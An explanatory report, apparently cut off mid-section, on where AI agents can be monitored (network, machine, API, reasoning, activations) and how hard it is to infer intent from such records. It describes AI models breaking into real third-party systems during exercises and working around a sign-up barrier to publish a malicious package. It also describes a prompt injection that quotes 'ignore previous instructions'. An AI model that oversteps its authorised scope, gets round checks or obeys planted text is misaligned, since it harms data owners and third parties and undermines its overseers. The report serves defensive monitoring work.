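# Where AI agents can be monitored, and which layers show enough to judge intent

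## What an agent does, where it can be watched, and what judging intent requires

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Companies give agents work such as writing code, filing expenses and searching inboxes, and an agent may run for many hours without anyone watching. Monitoring an agent means recording part of this activity and judging from the record whether the agent is doing what it should.

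The record can come from several layers, a layer being any point in the system where someone can place a monitor. These include the network, the machine the agent runs on, the model provider's API (the interface through which other programs send the model requests), the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning, and the numerical activity inside the model. Each layer captures different things and is accessible to different people. But a harmful action and a legitimate one can look exactly alike and differ only in purpose.

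### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. The harness, which is the program around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's message. The harness sends this prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a shell command that prints a file. If the model makes a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. One user message can set off hundreds of these rounds.

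The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into actions on the user's computer, such as opening a file. Every such action leaves at least two traces, the request in the model's text and the resulting event on the machine. Most monitoring tools capture only one of them, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues observe in *AgentSight* (2025).

Codex also re-sends the entire conversation with every request, so the provider repeatedly receives the trajectory (the full record of a run, with prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results in order), at least until it grows too long and a shorter substitute replaces it. But OpenAI's servers return the reasoning to the customer's machine only as a summary and an encrypted block. The machine sends the block back with the next request, and only the server decrypts it.

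### One upload, followed down the stack

Suppose a company uses an agent to match the invoices it has sent against the payments it has received. Partway through the job, the agent uploads a file of customer records to a storage service outside the company.

The upload begins inside the model. To produce each piece of text, the model computes many numbers, called activations, some of which may carry information about the upload's purpose. Before it acts, the model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then writes a tool call, perhaps to a function named "upload" with a file path and a destination. The harness receives the call in the API's response and runs it. The operating system starts a process, the process opens the file and then a connection, and software on the machine can log each step (security engineers call such logs endpoint telemetry). The file then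 leaves the machine as network packets. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic between a program and a server, hides the contents, but anyone along the route can still see the addresses, the timing and the amount of data.

| Layer | Model provider | Company that deploys the agent | Network operator | Storage service (outside party) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Yes | Only if it runs the model itself | No | No |
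| Chain of thought | Full text | In Codex, a summary | No | No |
| API requests and responses | Yes | Yes | Addresses, timing, size | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, as text | Yes | No | No |
| Processes and files on the machine | Only the output that the harness sends back | Yes | No | No |
| Packets of the upload | No | Yes | Addresses, timing, size | Its own end of the connection, and the file |

No single party in the table has everything, because the provider holds the upper layers and the deploying company the lower ones, with overlap at the API and the tool calls. This split also depends on the set-up. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read the activations itself, and no provider is watching. When the provider hosts a tool, as OpenAI does with web search in Codex, the search runs on the provider's side, so the customer's machine has no process to log. An AI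 developer that runs its own agents on its own machines can in principle record every layer up to the point where the packets leave.

### Three reasons for the same upload

At least three sequences of events could lead to this upload. In the backup case, the user asked for a backup. In the planted instruction case, an invoice contained a line of text telling any AI that read it to copy the customer file to outside storage, and the agent complied. In the workaround case, nobody asked for an upload, but the reconciliation tool rejected the file as too large, and the model routed it through outside storage to get around the limit. To make the problem as hard as possible, we assume that the file, destination and hour are the same in all three cases, so the uploads are identical byte for byte.

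The planted line is a prompt injection, which is text that someone puts in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent searching an inbox. One email contains an order to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker, which a vulnerable model might do. The harness adds whatever the agent reads to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Labels in the prompt mark which parts should carry more weight, but they work only if the model follows them. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors live traffic for them and pays outsiders to attempt them, but says these measures are no guarantee.

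The workaround is well documented. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which versions of Claude, its family of models, broke into real third-party systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. To open an account it needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it failed to find a way to pay for one. So it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. Nobody had planted an instruction, and across the four incidents Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

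### What "intent" covers

People who ask whether an agent "meant" to do something tend to combine three separate questions. The first is what the user wanted. The second is what goal the action served, wherever that goal came from, which is called the agent's operative goal. The third is whether someone with the authority to allow the action allowed it.

For the backup, the answers agree, provided the user is allowed to send customer data outside the company, which many employees are not. For the planted instruction, they differ completely, because the user wanted invoices reconciled and the upload served whoever wrote the instruction. In the workaround, the agent made the upload to reconcile the invoices, as the user wanted. A monitor that compared the user's purpose with the agent's operative goal would find a match, even though the agent lacked permission for the upload.

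Authorisation is a useful test because it can be applied without a theory of how the model works internally. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise, the model took "unsanctioned actions" in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines these as actions that went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, without referring to the model's goals.

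But someone has to set the scope first, and in the four incidents from the September assessment, none of the prompts stated which systems were in bounds. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but then assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. Written, machine-checkable specifications of what an agent may do would help, but Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that the field has no shared discipline for producing them.

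### A test for intended outcomes

An agent's operative goal is harder to determine than whether it had permission, and there is a formal literature on how to do it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the rough rule that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted as they did had they known the action would not affect whether it occurred. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this idea by asking what the agent would do if it were going to get the outcome anyway.

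In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were going to be wrecked whatever he did, he would still light the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would burn.

The rough rule breaks when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, each death being worth the trouble to him on its own. If the bomb could not affect one victim he would still plant it for the other, and the same holds the other way round, so the rule implies that he intended neither death. The repair is to look for a set of outcomes. An agent that does *a* when it could have done *b* intends the set *Y* if *b*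 would be at least as good for it once *Y* is fixed the way *a* would have left it:

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b*, with *Y* fixed as under *a*

The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set passes. That condition keeps the side effects out.

Ward and colleagues found another fault: under the older definition, an agent can count as intending something it cannot influence. Suppose a recommendation algorithm is rewarded when the user keeps watching, and the best outcome for it is a user who falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends to bring about watching only in that case, which is the only one it can do nothing about. Their own version requires that the agent's decision cause the outcome, at least in the agent's own picture of the world.

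On both accounts, an agent intends the steps towards its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, and if somebody tries to switch it off on the way, it intends to prevent that too. In the same way, the invoice agent intends the upload in its workaround, because the upload would be pointless if the tool accepted the file. It does not intend to expose the customers' data, which is a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. A monitor built to catch only agents that aim at harm would therefore miss the workaround. Lawyers have a wider notion, indirect intent, which also covers the near-certain side effects of what someone set out to do, and by that standard the agent might well have intended the exposure.

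The test does separate the three explanations, though. Guaranteeing that a good backup already exists would stop the upload only if the agent was making a backup. Letting the reconciliation tool accept large files would stop it only if the agent was working around the tool's size limit. If the agent was following a planted line, neither change would stop the upload, but deleting the line would. A monitor records what happened, but the test depends on what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to re-run the agent with those changes.

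### Running the test on real models

Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. They proved that the test, which checks whether an agent changes its behaviour once an outcome is guaranteed, gives the same answer about intent as examining the agent's beliefs and preferences. The proof assumes that the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when that leaves it strictly better off. GPT-4 meets that assumption only loosely, but some results looked sensible. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

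The test went wrong in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, naming the explosive made it clear what the text was, or shifted the model from being helpful towards being harmless. Ward and colleagues leave both explanations open. An edit meant to hold one outcome fixed can easily change something else too.

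Anthropic later used a similar method on its own incidents. In July 2026, it had reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this on what the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, the company had concluded that these statements did not justify such strong claims, and it re-ran the transcripts from chosen points with the evidence in them edited. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the transcript held clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when the signs that it was on the real internet became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous.

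Both agents had broken into real systems, and the record of the break-ins alone would not have established this difference between them. The re-runs also showed that a single run can prove little. A third model, an internal one, had appeared to show good character by stopping its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but it kept going on most of the re-runs.

### Whether models have goals to find

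One philosophical objection is that a model's "goal" may be only a convenient description. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a high score shows only how well some formal model fits the system. In the standard example they use, a mouse walks through a maze towards cheese. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the same walk fits all three. Likewise, a log in which the invoice agent uploads the file and carries on is consistent with three goals: "reconcile the invoices", "reconcile them by any means" and "make the error message go away".

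Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related worry in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, based on practical work at Google DeepMind. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens doors. An observer would have to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical to tell which. They think it is difficult at best to attribute beliefs and goals to current language models, and that the question may have no determinate answer. They still recommend the same partial remedy of putting the model in closely related situations and seeing what changes.

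*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that describing agents as having goals is a useful abstraction for explaining and predicting what they do. It also warns against relying on behaviour alone, because a system with bad goals could behave well whenever that served those goals. It therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, small classifiers that look for goal-related information in the activations.

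The objection matters less for monitoring than it first appears to. An investigator deciding whether to shut an agent down mostly needs to predict whether it will do the same thing when it next meets an obstacle, and whether it will stop if someone says no. A description of the agent's goal that predicts these correctly is good enough, whether or not the agent really has that goal. The objection does weaken any claim to have inferred a detailed motive from a single log.

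### The arithmetic of rare harm

Even if all of that were solved and a monitor could recognise harmful sessions fairly well, most of its alerts could still be false, because most sessions are harmless. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of those while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million sessions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about 1 in 112, would be real.

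The same calculation in odds shows how much stronger the evidence would need to be. Before any alert, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert is 90 times more likely in a harmful session than in a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 111. Reaching even odds would take evidence about 10,000 times more likely in harmful sessions than in harmless ones. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions would then have to raise a false alarm on only about one harmless session in 11,000. Being 90% sure that a session is harmful would take evidence about 90,000 times more likely in harmful sessions.

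Real searches have this problem. After Anthropic found its fourth incident, it widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access such as public IP addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that matched more closely. The company found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about, which comprised seven runs. That is about one run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

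The upload to outside storage is weak evidence in this way. If every harmful session contained one, and so did one harmless session in fifty, seeing an upload would multiply the odds of harm by 50. Studying the packets more closely would not raise that figure, because a harmless backup sends the same packets. Context can raise it, for example if the user never mentioned a backup and the destination appears only in an invoice the agent opened a minute earlier. Harmless sessions like that must be very rare. Independent pieces of evidence also combine, so two that each multiply the odds by 90 together multiply them by 8,100, which is nearly enough for even odds. But a network alarm and an alarm on the machine set off by the same upload are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

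## Network traffic: how encryption ended most content inspection

A company can monitor its network without help from whoever built the agent. It can put a device between its machines and the internet, and the device will record every connection, whichever program opened it. Until about ten years ago, such a device could also read most of the web traffic that passed through it.

### Reading the contents

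Data crosses a network in packets, usually no larger than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a header with the source and destination addresses, and a payload containing a piece of the data. Deep packet inspection means reading the payloads as well as the headers.

Packets can arrive out of order or twice, so the device first uses numbers in their headers to rebuild the stream of bytes that the receiving program gets. Then it works out which protocol the stream uses. The port number is a hint, but programs can use any port, so the device also checks the bytes. An ordinary web request, for instance, opens with a word such as GET or POST, followed by a path. Identifying the protocol lets the device split the stream into parts, such as a file name and a body, and compare each part with a list of rules. A rule might match a byte sequence from a known virus, or a run of digits that passes the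 checksum used on payment cards.

On an unencrypted connection, such a device could read the whole customer file as the invoice agent uploaded it. If the file contained card numbers, a rule against sending them out would stop the upload, but it would do so in the backup, planted instruction and workaround cases, because the bytes are the same in all three. If the file held only names and addresses and no rule covered them, the upload would go through.

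Inspection might have helped more with the invoice. The device could read it on its way in and search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". But the search would also flag a security newsletter that quoted the phrase, and it would miss a planted instruction worded differently. Even a correct match would show only that the agent received the instruction, not that it acted on it.

### How the contents disappeared

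In 2015, 30–45% of page loads in Google Chrome used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic with TLS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share reached 95–99% around 2020 and has mostly levelled off since. Much of the remainder goes to private addresses, such as office intranets and home routers. Excluding these, HTTPS accounts for 98% of page loads on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before making an unencrypted connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026).

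Automated programs use encryption less often than people do. On the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, humans used encryption for 98.60% of their requests in mid-2026 and bots for 87.80%, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). An agent that fetches web pages is also a bot, so an observer may still be able to read a little of what it downloads, but its exchanges with the big model providers are encrypted with TLS.

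Encrypting the contents still left the start of each connection readable. In these first messages, called the handshake, a program and a server agree on keys. In older versions of TLS, the server sent its certificate, which names the site, in plain text. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, encrypts the certificate and most of the rest of the handshake. A revised text replaced the 2018 standard in July 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). TLS 1.3 and QUIC together covered 93.89% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

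QUIC is a newer way of delivering packets, with encryption built in. It encrypts the sequence numbers and acknowledgements that TCP, the traditional method, leaves readable to anyone along the route. HTTP/3, the latest version of the web protocol, runs on QUIC, but HTTP/3's share of requests to Cloudflare fell from 22.98% to 20.17% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) links the fall to the growth of bots, which often use old software libraries.

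The site's name still leaked in two ways. Before connecting, a program looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS), traditionally in plain text. Standards for encrypting these lookups have existed since 2016, but a company can still read them if its machines use its own DNS server. The name also appears in the program's first handshake message, so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate.

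Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a standard in March 2026, closes this second leak. Under *RFC 9849*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, the program writes two opening messages. The real one names the site. The program encrypts it with the hosting provider's public key and puts it inside an outer message that names only the provider. Anyone watching learns which provider the program is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites. The provider still learns the site's name, and if it also handles the site's encryption, as many do, it can read the contents too.

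*The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) found ECH on 1.1 million of 13.4 million domains, or about 8%, in February 2025. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. In mid-2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. But Firefox made only roughly 180 million ECH connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it had no usable key for the server and sent a dummy message instead.

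Sites that offer ECH can still have their names exposed. The researchers loaded 150,778 of them in an automated browser. The first connection hid the name 97% of the time, but on 8.9% of the sites at least one request to the same domain exposed it, often because a subdomain such as "www" or "cdn" lacked ECH. Almost every page load exposed some name, mostly because pages load material from other companies that do not support ECH.

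These figures describe browsers, but agents often use command-line programs. Many of those rely on OpenSSL, an encryption library that did not support ECH in early 2026, so their connections probably still showed the site's name. A company can also turn ECH off on the machines it manages. Encryption has therefore hidden less from the company that deploys an agent than from an internet provider or anyone else further along the route.

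### What is left to observe

Unless the company decrypts the traffic at a proxy, which has drawbacks, an observer can see only the addresses at both ends, the size and timing of the packets, the total volume in each direction, and the unencrypted part of the handshake. That part includes the encryption methods the program offers and their order, which vary between programs, so an observer can often tell a browser from a Python script.

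IP addresses identify less than they used to, because large hosting companies put many sites behind the same address. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) considers how a government might pick out valuable encrypted traffic to store. With ECH and shared hosting, the government would have to guess from packet sizes and timing, which is noisy and takes a lot of computing. Blocking also becomes less precise. Hajda and colleagues note that Russia blocks handshakes that carry Cloudflare's shared outer name. This stops ECH for all the sites behind that name.

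### Inferring a topic from packet sizes

Researchers have worked for years on classifying encrypted traffic, for instance to guess which website someone is visiting. They can do this because TLS hides a message's contents but adds only a roughly constant amount to its length. Language models leak more than most websites because many services stream replies token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so packet sizes follow token lengths. Earlier studies used these sizes to reconstruct plausible versions of replies, and used a reply's total length to infer which language a model was translating into.

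In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic and wrote 100 versions of the question with a model's help. They put each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted replies, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

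The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if a classifier can find every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and usually needed only the packet sizes. It scored 82–84% on Google's Gemini models, and 71% and 78% on two of Amazon's. Some of the more resistant services send tokens in large batches, which makes the length of each token harder to infer. The Amazon models mostly did not do this, and the researchers were not sure what protected them.

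Target conversations would be much rarer in real traffic than in this test, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target one. They estimated that, for 17 models, an observer who accepted finding only 20% of the target conversations would have no false alarms.

That estimate rests on a small sample. For four models, the projected share of correct alerts drops to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce exactly this figure, so each test probably contained about that many. A perfect score then means no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations, which is still compatible (at 95% confidence) with a false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 780. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the target conversations would get 64 false alarms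 for each correct alert. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these projections should be interpreted conservatively, although they think the consistency across models points to a real risk.

After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of padding to streamed replies, as Cloudflare had done earlier. In a test on GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but helped much less with GPT-4o mini. Injecting fake packets also helped, but required two to three times the traffic. None of the fixes was complete, though the researchers judged that padding probably leaves no practical risk from current techniques.

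### From the laboratory to live traffic

A classifier trained on one set of captures usually does worse on live traffic. In this experiment, the connections came from cloud machines running one kind of query, and every conversation was a single question and answer. In an office, people ask about subjects that were in neither training set, connections drop packets, and several programs may connect to the same provider at once. The traffic also changes over time, since a provider can alter its padding or replace a model at any point. The mix of clients changes too. According to TechnologyChecker, bots' share of Cloudflare's requests rose from 33.21% to 35.49% in one quarter of 2026.

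The method may not stay weak. McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy kept rising as they added training data, and they expect an observer to learn more from long conversations, or from several by the same user.

Knowing the topic still reveals little about the purpose. A compliance officer and a money launderer could both ask whether money laundering is ever legal, and might get much the same answer. The invoice agent's purpose is even harder to judge, because the subject is invoices in all three cases.

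### What agents look like from the network

In the example, the company's firewall would log a connection from the agent's machine to a storage service, with the time and the number of bytes sent. This is a useful alert if nothing at the company normally uses that service. But if the company keeps its own backups there, the address doesn't help, because the service's other customers, including whoever planted the instruction, may use the same address.

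Connections to the model provider are even harder to interpret. Many agents in many companies contact the same few providers, so the address doesn't reveal the task. Volume is misleading too, because an agent like Codex re-sends the whole conversation with every request. If each of 100 rounds adds 10 kilobytes, the conversation ends up 1 megabyte long, but the agent has sent about 50 megabytes (ignoring compression). Another agent, given a short question, might send almost nothing. A company that looked for machines sending more and more data to an outside party would flag the first agent even though it was working normally. A list of 5,000 customers at 100 bytes each takes up only half a megabyte, which is easy to miss among the 50 megabytes of normal traffic.

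The company's firewall also cannot log or block anything the agent does through tools hosted by the provider, such as web search in Codex, because those connections never cross the company's network.

### Containment without a motive

Network defenders can fairly reply that they rarely need to know why a program is sending data somewhere to stop it. The invoice agent needs to reach the accounting system and the model provider. If the firewall blocks everything else, the upload fails in all three cases. The person who only wanted a backup has to ask for an exception, which is a nuisance but much less harmful than losing the customer file.

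Such a rule also avoids much of the problem caused by harm being rare. Most of the connections it blocks will be harmless, just as most of a monitor's alerts are false, but refusing a connection doesn't involve accusing anyone and may need no investigation. A working block on internet access would have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, whatever the models believed about their targets.

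Containment works best when the agent's job is narrow enough that its destinations can be listed in advance. An agent that does open-ended research or installs software needs access to much of the web, and it could leak data through any site it is allowed to send data to. A limit on data volume can catch the transfer of a large database but not a short customer list.

After a block, someone must also decide whether the agent should carry on. The firewall log can help a little. A single refused connection fits all three explanations, but if the agent tries one storage service after another, it is probably looking for a way around the refusal. The log still doesn't show whether it is doing so to finish the reconciliation or to obey the line in the invoice.

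## Decrypting traffic in the middle: what interception recovers and what it weakens

A company can read its agents' encrypted traffic through TLS interception, in which a device between the agent's machine and the internet (a middlebox) decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. This recovers most of what deep packet inspection lost to encryption. But the middlebox also takes over the client's job of checking that the server is genuine, and researchers reported in 2017 that nearly all the products they tested made connections less secure.

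### How a middlebox gets between client and server

When a program opens a TLS connection, the server presents a certificate that ties the site's name to a public key and is signed by a certificate authority. The program accepts the certificate only if the signature traces back to an authority on its list of trusted roots. Authorities issue a site's certificate only to whoever controls the site, so a middlebox can't normally impersonate the storage service in the invoice example.

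An administrator gets around this by adding the middlebox's root certificate to each machine's list of trusted roots. When the agent connects to the storage service, the middlebox answers instead, with a certificate it has just generated for the service's name and signed with its own key. The agent's program accepts the certificate, and the middlebox reads the plaintext, opens a second TLS connection to the real service and passes the data on.

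The client can then no longer check the real server directly, because it never sees the server's certificate or the encryption methods used on the second connection. If the middlebox skips a check, every machine behind it loses that check, and the connection still looks normal to the client.

### How much traffic was intercepted, and how badly

The main measurement comes from *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017), which showed how a website can detect that a visitor's connection has been intercepted. A browser sends its name and version with each web request. A middlebox usually passes these on but makes its own handshake with the website. Because handshakes vary between programs, the middlebox's handshake doesn't match the browser named in the request. For example, 82% of the intercepted connections offered heartbeat, an option that none of the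 four major browsers had ever supported.

The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes from three sources. They found interception on 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of those to Cloudflare from large US networks. Two earlier studies using other methods had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain. The raw rate was 31%, mostly because command-line programs and bots often claim to be browsers, which also produces a mismatch. The researchers filtered out what they could but still warned against relying on the exact number. Repeating the study would be harder now that bots send over a third of Cloudflare's requests, because traffic from an agent that claims to be a browser would look intercepted. On the shopping sites, where the researchers could identify the intercepting product,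 antivirus software accounted for 58% of the interception and corporate proxies for 35%.

To measure the damage, they graded each connection. An A meant it was as good as a modern browser's, and a B meant its settings were not ideal but it was not vulnerable to any known attack. A C meant it was vulnerable to a known attack or offered RC4, an outdated cipher. An F meant an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt it, for instance because the product did not validate certificates. They then compared the grade the visitor's browser would have received with the grade of the connection that reached the server.

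| Intercepted connections | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites, all | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, corporate middleboxes | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares for "less secure" (97%, 32% and 54%), but its grade-by-grade breakdown adds up to the figures in the table. Interception did not cause every F. At Cloudflare, 1.5 of the 16 percentage points came from browsers so old that they would have earned an F without interception. Interception helped some other old browsers because the middlebox's software was newer than theirs.

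The corporate middleboxes did worst, and the researchers' tests of twelve products with default settings suggest why. Eleven weakened connections, and five earned an F. The exception, made by Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of ciphers and earned an A. Even that grade was generous, because the grading ignored further checks that browsers make and none of the products did.

These figures measure only how much interception weakens security. Grooten (2017), in *Security products and HTTPS*, argues that weaker encryption can still be a net gain if the product blocks enough malware, at least for people whose machines are not already well protected. The study behind these figures can't settle this, since it counted neither the attacks that middleboxes stopped nor the attacks they let in. It does show that much of the weakening was avoidable, because a middlebox could inspect traffic without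 offering broken ciphers.

### Official warnings and later tests

Within three weeks of the study's presentation, the US government team US-CERT issued an alert, *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, which the cybersecurity agency CISA now hosts. US-CERT advised organisations to weigh the pros and cons before intercepting traffic and to test their interception products. The test uses a public website with deliberately faulty certificates. If a machine with direct internet access refuses to connect to one of the site's pages, a machine behind the middlebox should refuse too.

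In November 2019 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned about the root certificate. The main risk, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019), is that someone could abuse the middlebox's signing authority to issue unauthorised certificates that every client trusts. The NSA said the risks could be mitigated and did not tell companies to stop inspecting traffic.

In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) tested 13 products between July 2017 and March 2018 and concluded that telling vendors about flaws had had limited effect. Four products did not validate certificates at all by default. Three used a root key that was the same in every copy of the product, so anyone with one copy could impersonate websites to its other users. Microsoft's product, which had not validated any certificates in 2016,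 now did. WebTitan's still did not, and its newest version had started accepting SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS.

*On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) gives a somewhat better picture. It reports 49 certificate tests run in 2022 on two proxies, mitmproxy and Squid, and two antivirus products. The proxies refused certificates from unknown authorities, and the antivirus products at least showed a warning. But all except ESET's antivirus accepted certificates that the issuing authority had revoked, as it may do after someone steals the site's key. Squid's results are also relevant to corporate products, because at least one in the 2018 study used it for interception. Still, four products are a small sample, and none was a corporate appliance of the kind that did worst in 2017. The 2017 percentages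 describe software from 2015 and 2016, and these later tests don't update them.

Interception did not decline after the warnings. In March 2019, *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, by Cloudflare employees Fisher and Valenta, reported that 11.3% of requests to Cloudflare were intercepted. Their dashboard showed 18.6%, but that figure was inflated because it excluded requests from unrecognised programs. They found little change from the earlier 10.9%, although that figure covered only large US networks.

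### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Some companies could also read traffic without a middlebox in the connection. In one mode of older TLS, the client chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. Anyone with the matching private key could decrypt recorded traffic, even years later. Banks and other large companies copied the traffic inside their data centres, gave the monitoring equipment their servers' private keys, and decrypted the copies.

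TLS 1.3 removed this mode. The two sides now create temporary keys for each connection, and the server's long-term key only proves its identity. Someone who steals the long-term key can no longer decrypt past traffic, a property called forward secrecy, but monitoring equipment that holds the key can't decrypt traffic either.

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a US financial industry group, asked the working group designing TLS 1.3 to delay it until someone had found a workable solution. He argued that intercepting connections at every monitoring point would add delay, complicate key management and put production systems at risk (quoted in Ladd, 2016). Installing monitoring software on every machine would be even harder and would not give the same view of the network. *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (Fenter and Witty, 2016) illustrates the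 scale with one internet-facing application out of 1,500, whose traffic passed through several firewalls and load balancers.

The operators' best argument was that financial firms have a legal duty to keep records of certain communications. Kennedy (2016) pointed out that a firm can sack an employee who gets round the controls but remains liable for the missing record. In another message in the thread, *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), he described the problem as a conflict between two security requirements and asked the designers to give private networks as much thought as the public internet.

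Ladd replied that BITS should not "pretend your problems are our problems". Other participants pointed out that the move towards forward secrecy had been public since 2013, so companies had had years to prepare. The stronger objection was that a means of decryption built in for banks would be available to any network owner who could pressure people into accepting it, because the same protocol runs in data centres and on the public internet.

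Housley and Droms (2018) tried to meet this objection in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* by making decryption opt-in. Both client and server would have to agree before a third party could read their connection. But the agreement would be visible on the network, so a network owner could block everyone who declined. Supporters replied that a school or an employer that wanted to snoop could already install a middlebox. One opponent, who used to write middlebox software, thought that being hard to install gave some protection, because every client has to trust the new root certificate.

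According to the minutes of a March 2018 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body responsible for TLS, Ben Kaduk asked why the protocol needed a feature for this when a company that runs both ends of a connection can arrange to share the keys. The proposal expired, and TLS 1.3 came out that year without it. Intercepting middleboxes still work with TLS 1.3 because they have an ordinary connection on each side.

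Kaduk's question seems to have been the right one for data centres. The lost method would do little for monitoring agents, because it worked only where the company held the server's private key. That might cover the invoice agent's connection to the accounting system, but not its connections to the model provider or the storage service.

Researchers have also tried to redesign TLS so that middleboxes take part openly. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes several such designs. In one, the client and server give each middlebox permission to read or write particular parts of the traffic. In another, middleboxes join with the client's consent and must prove what software they run, which requires special hardware. All these designs need changes to software at the ends of the connection, so they are much harder to deploy than a new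 root certificate.

### What interception recovers from an agent

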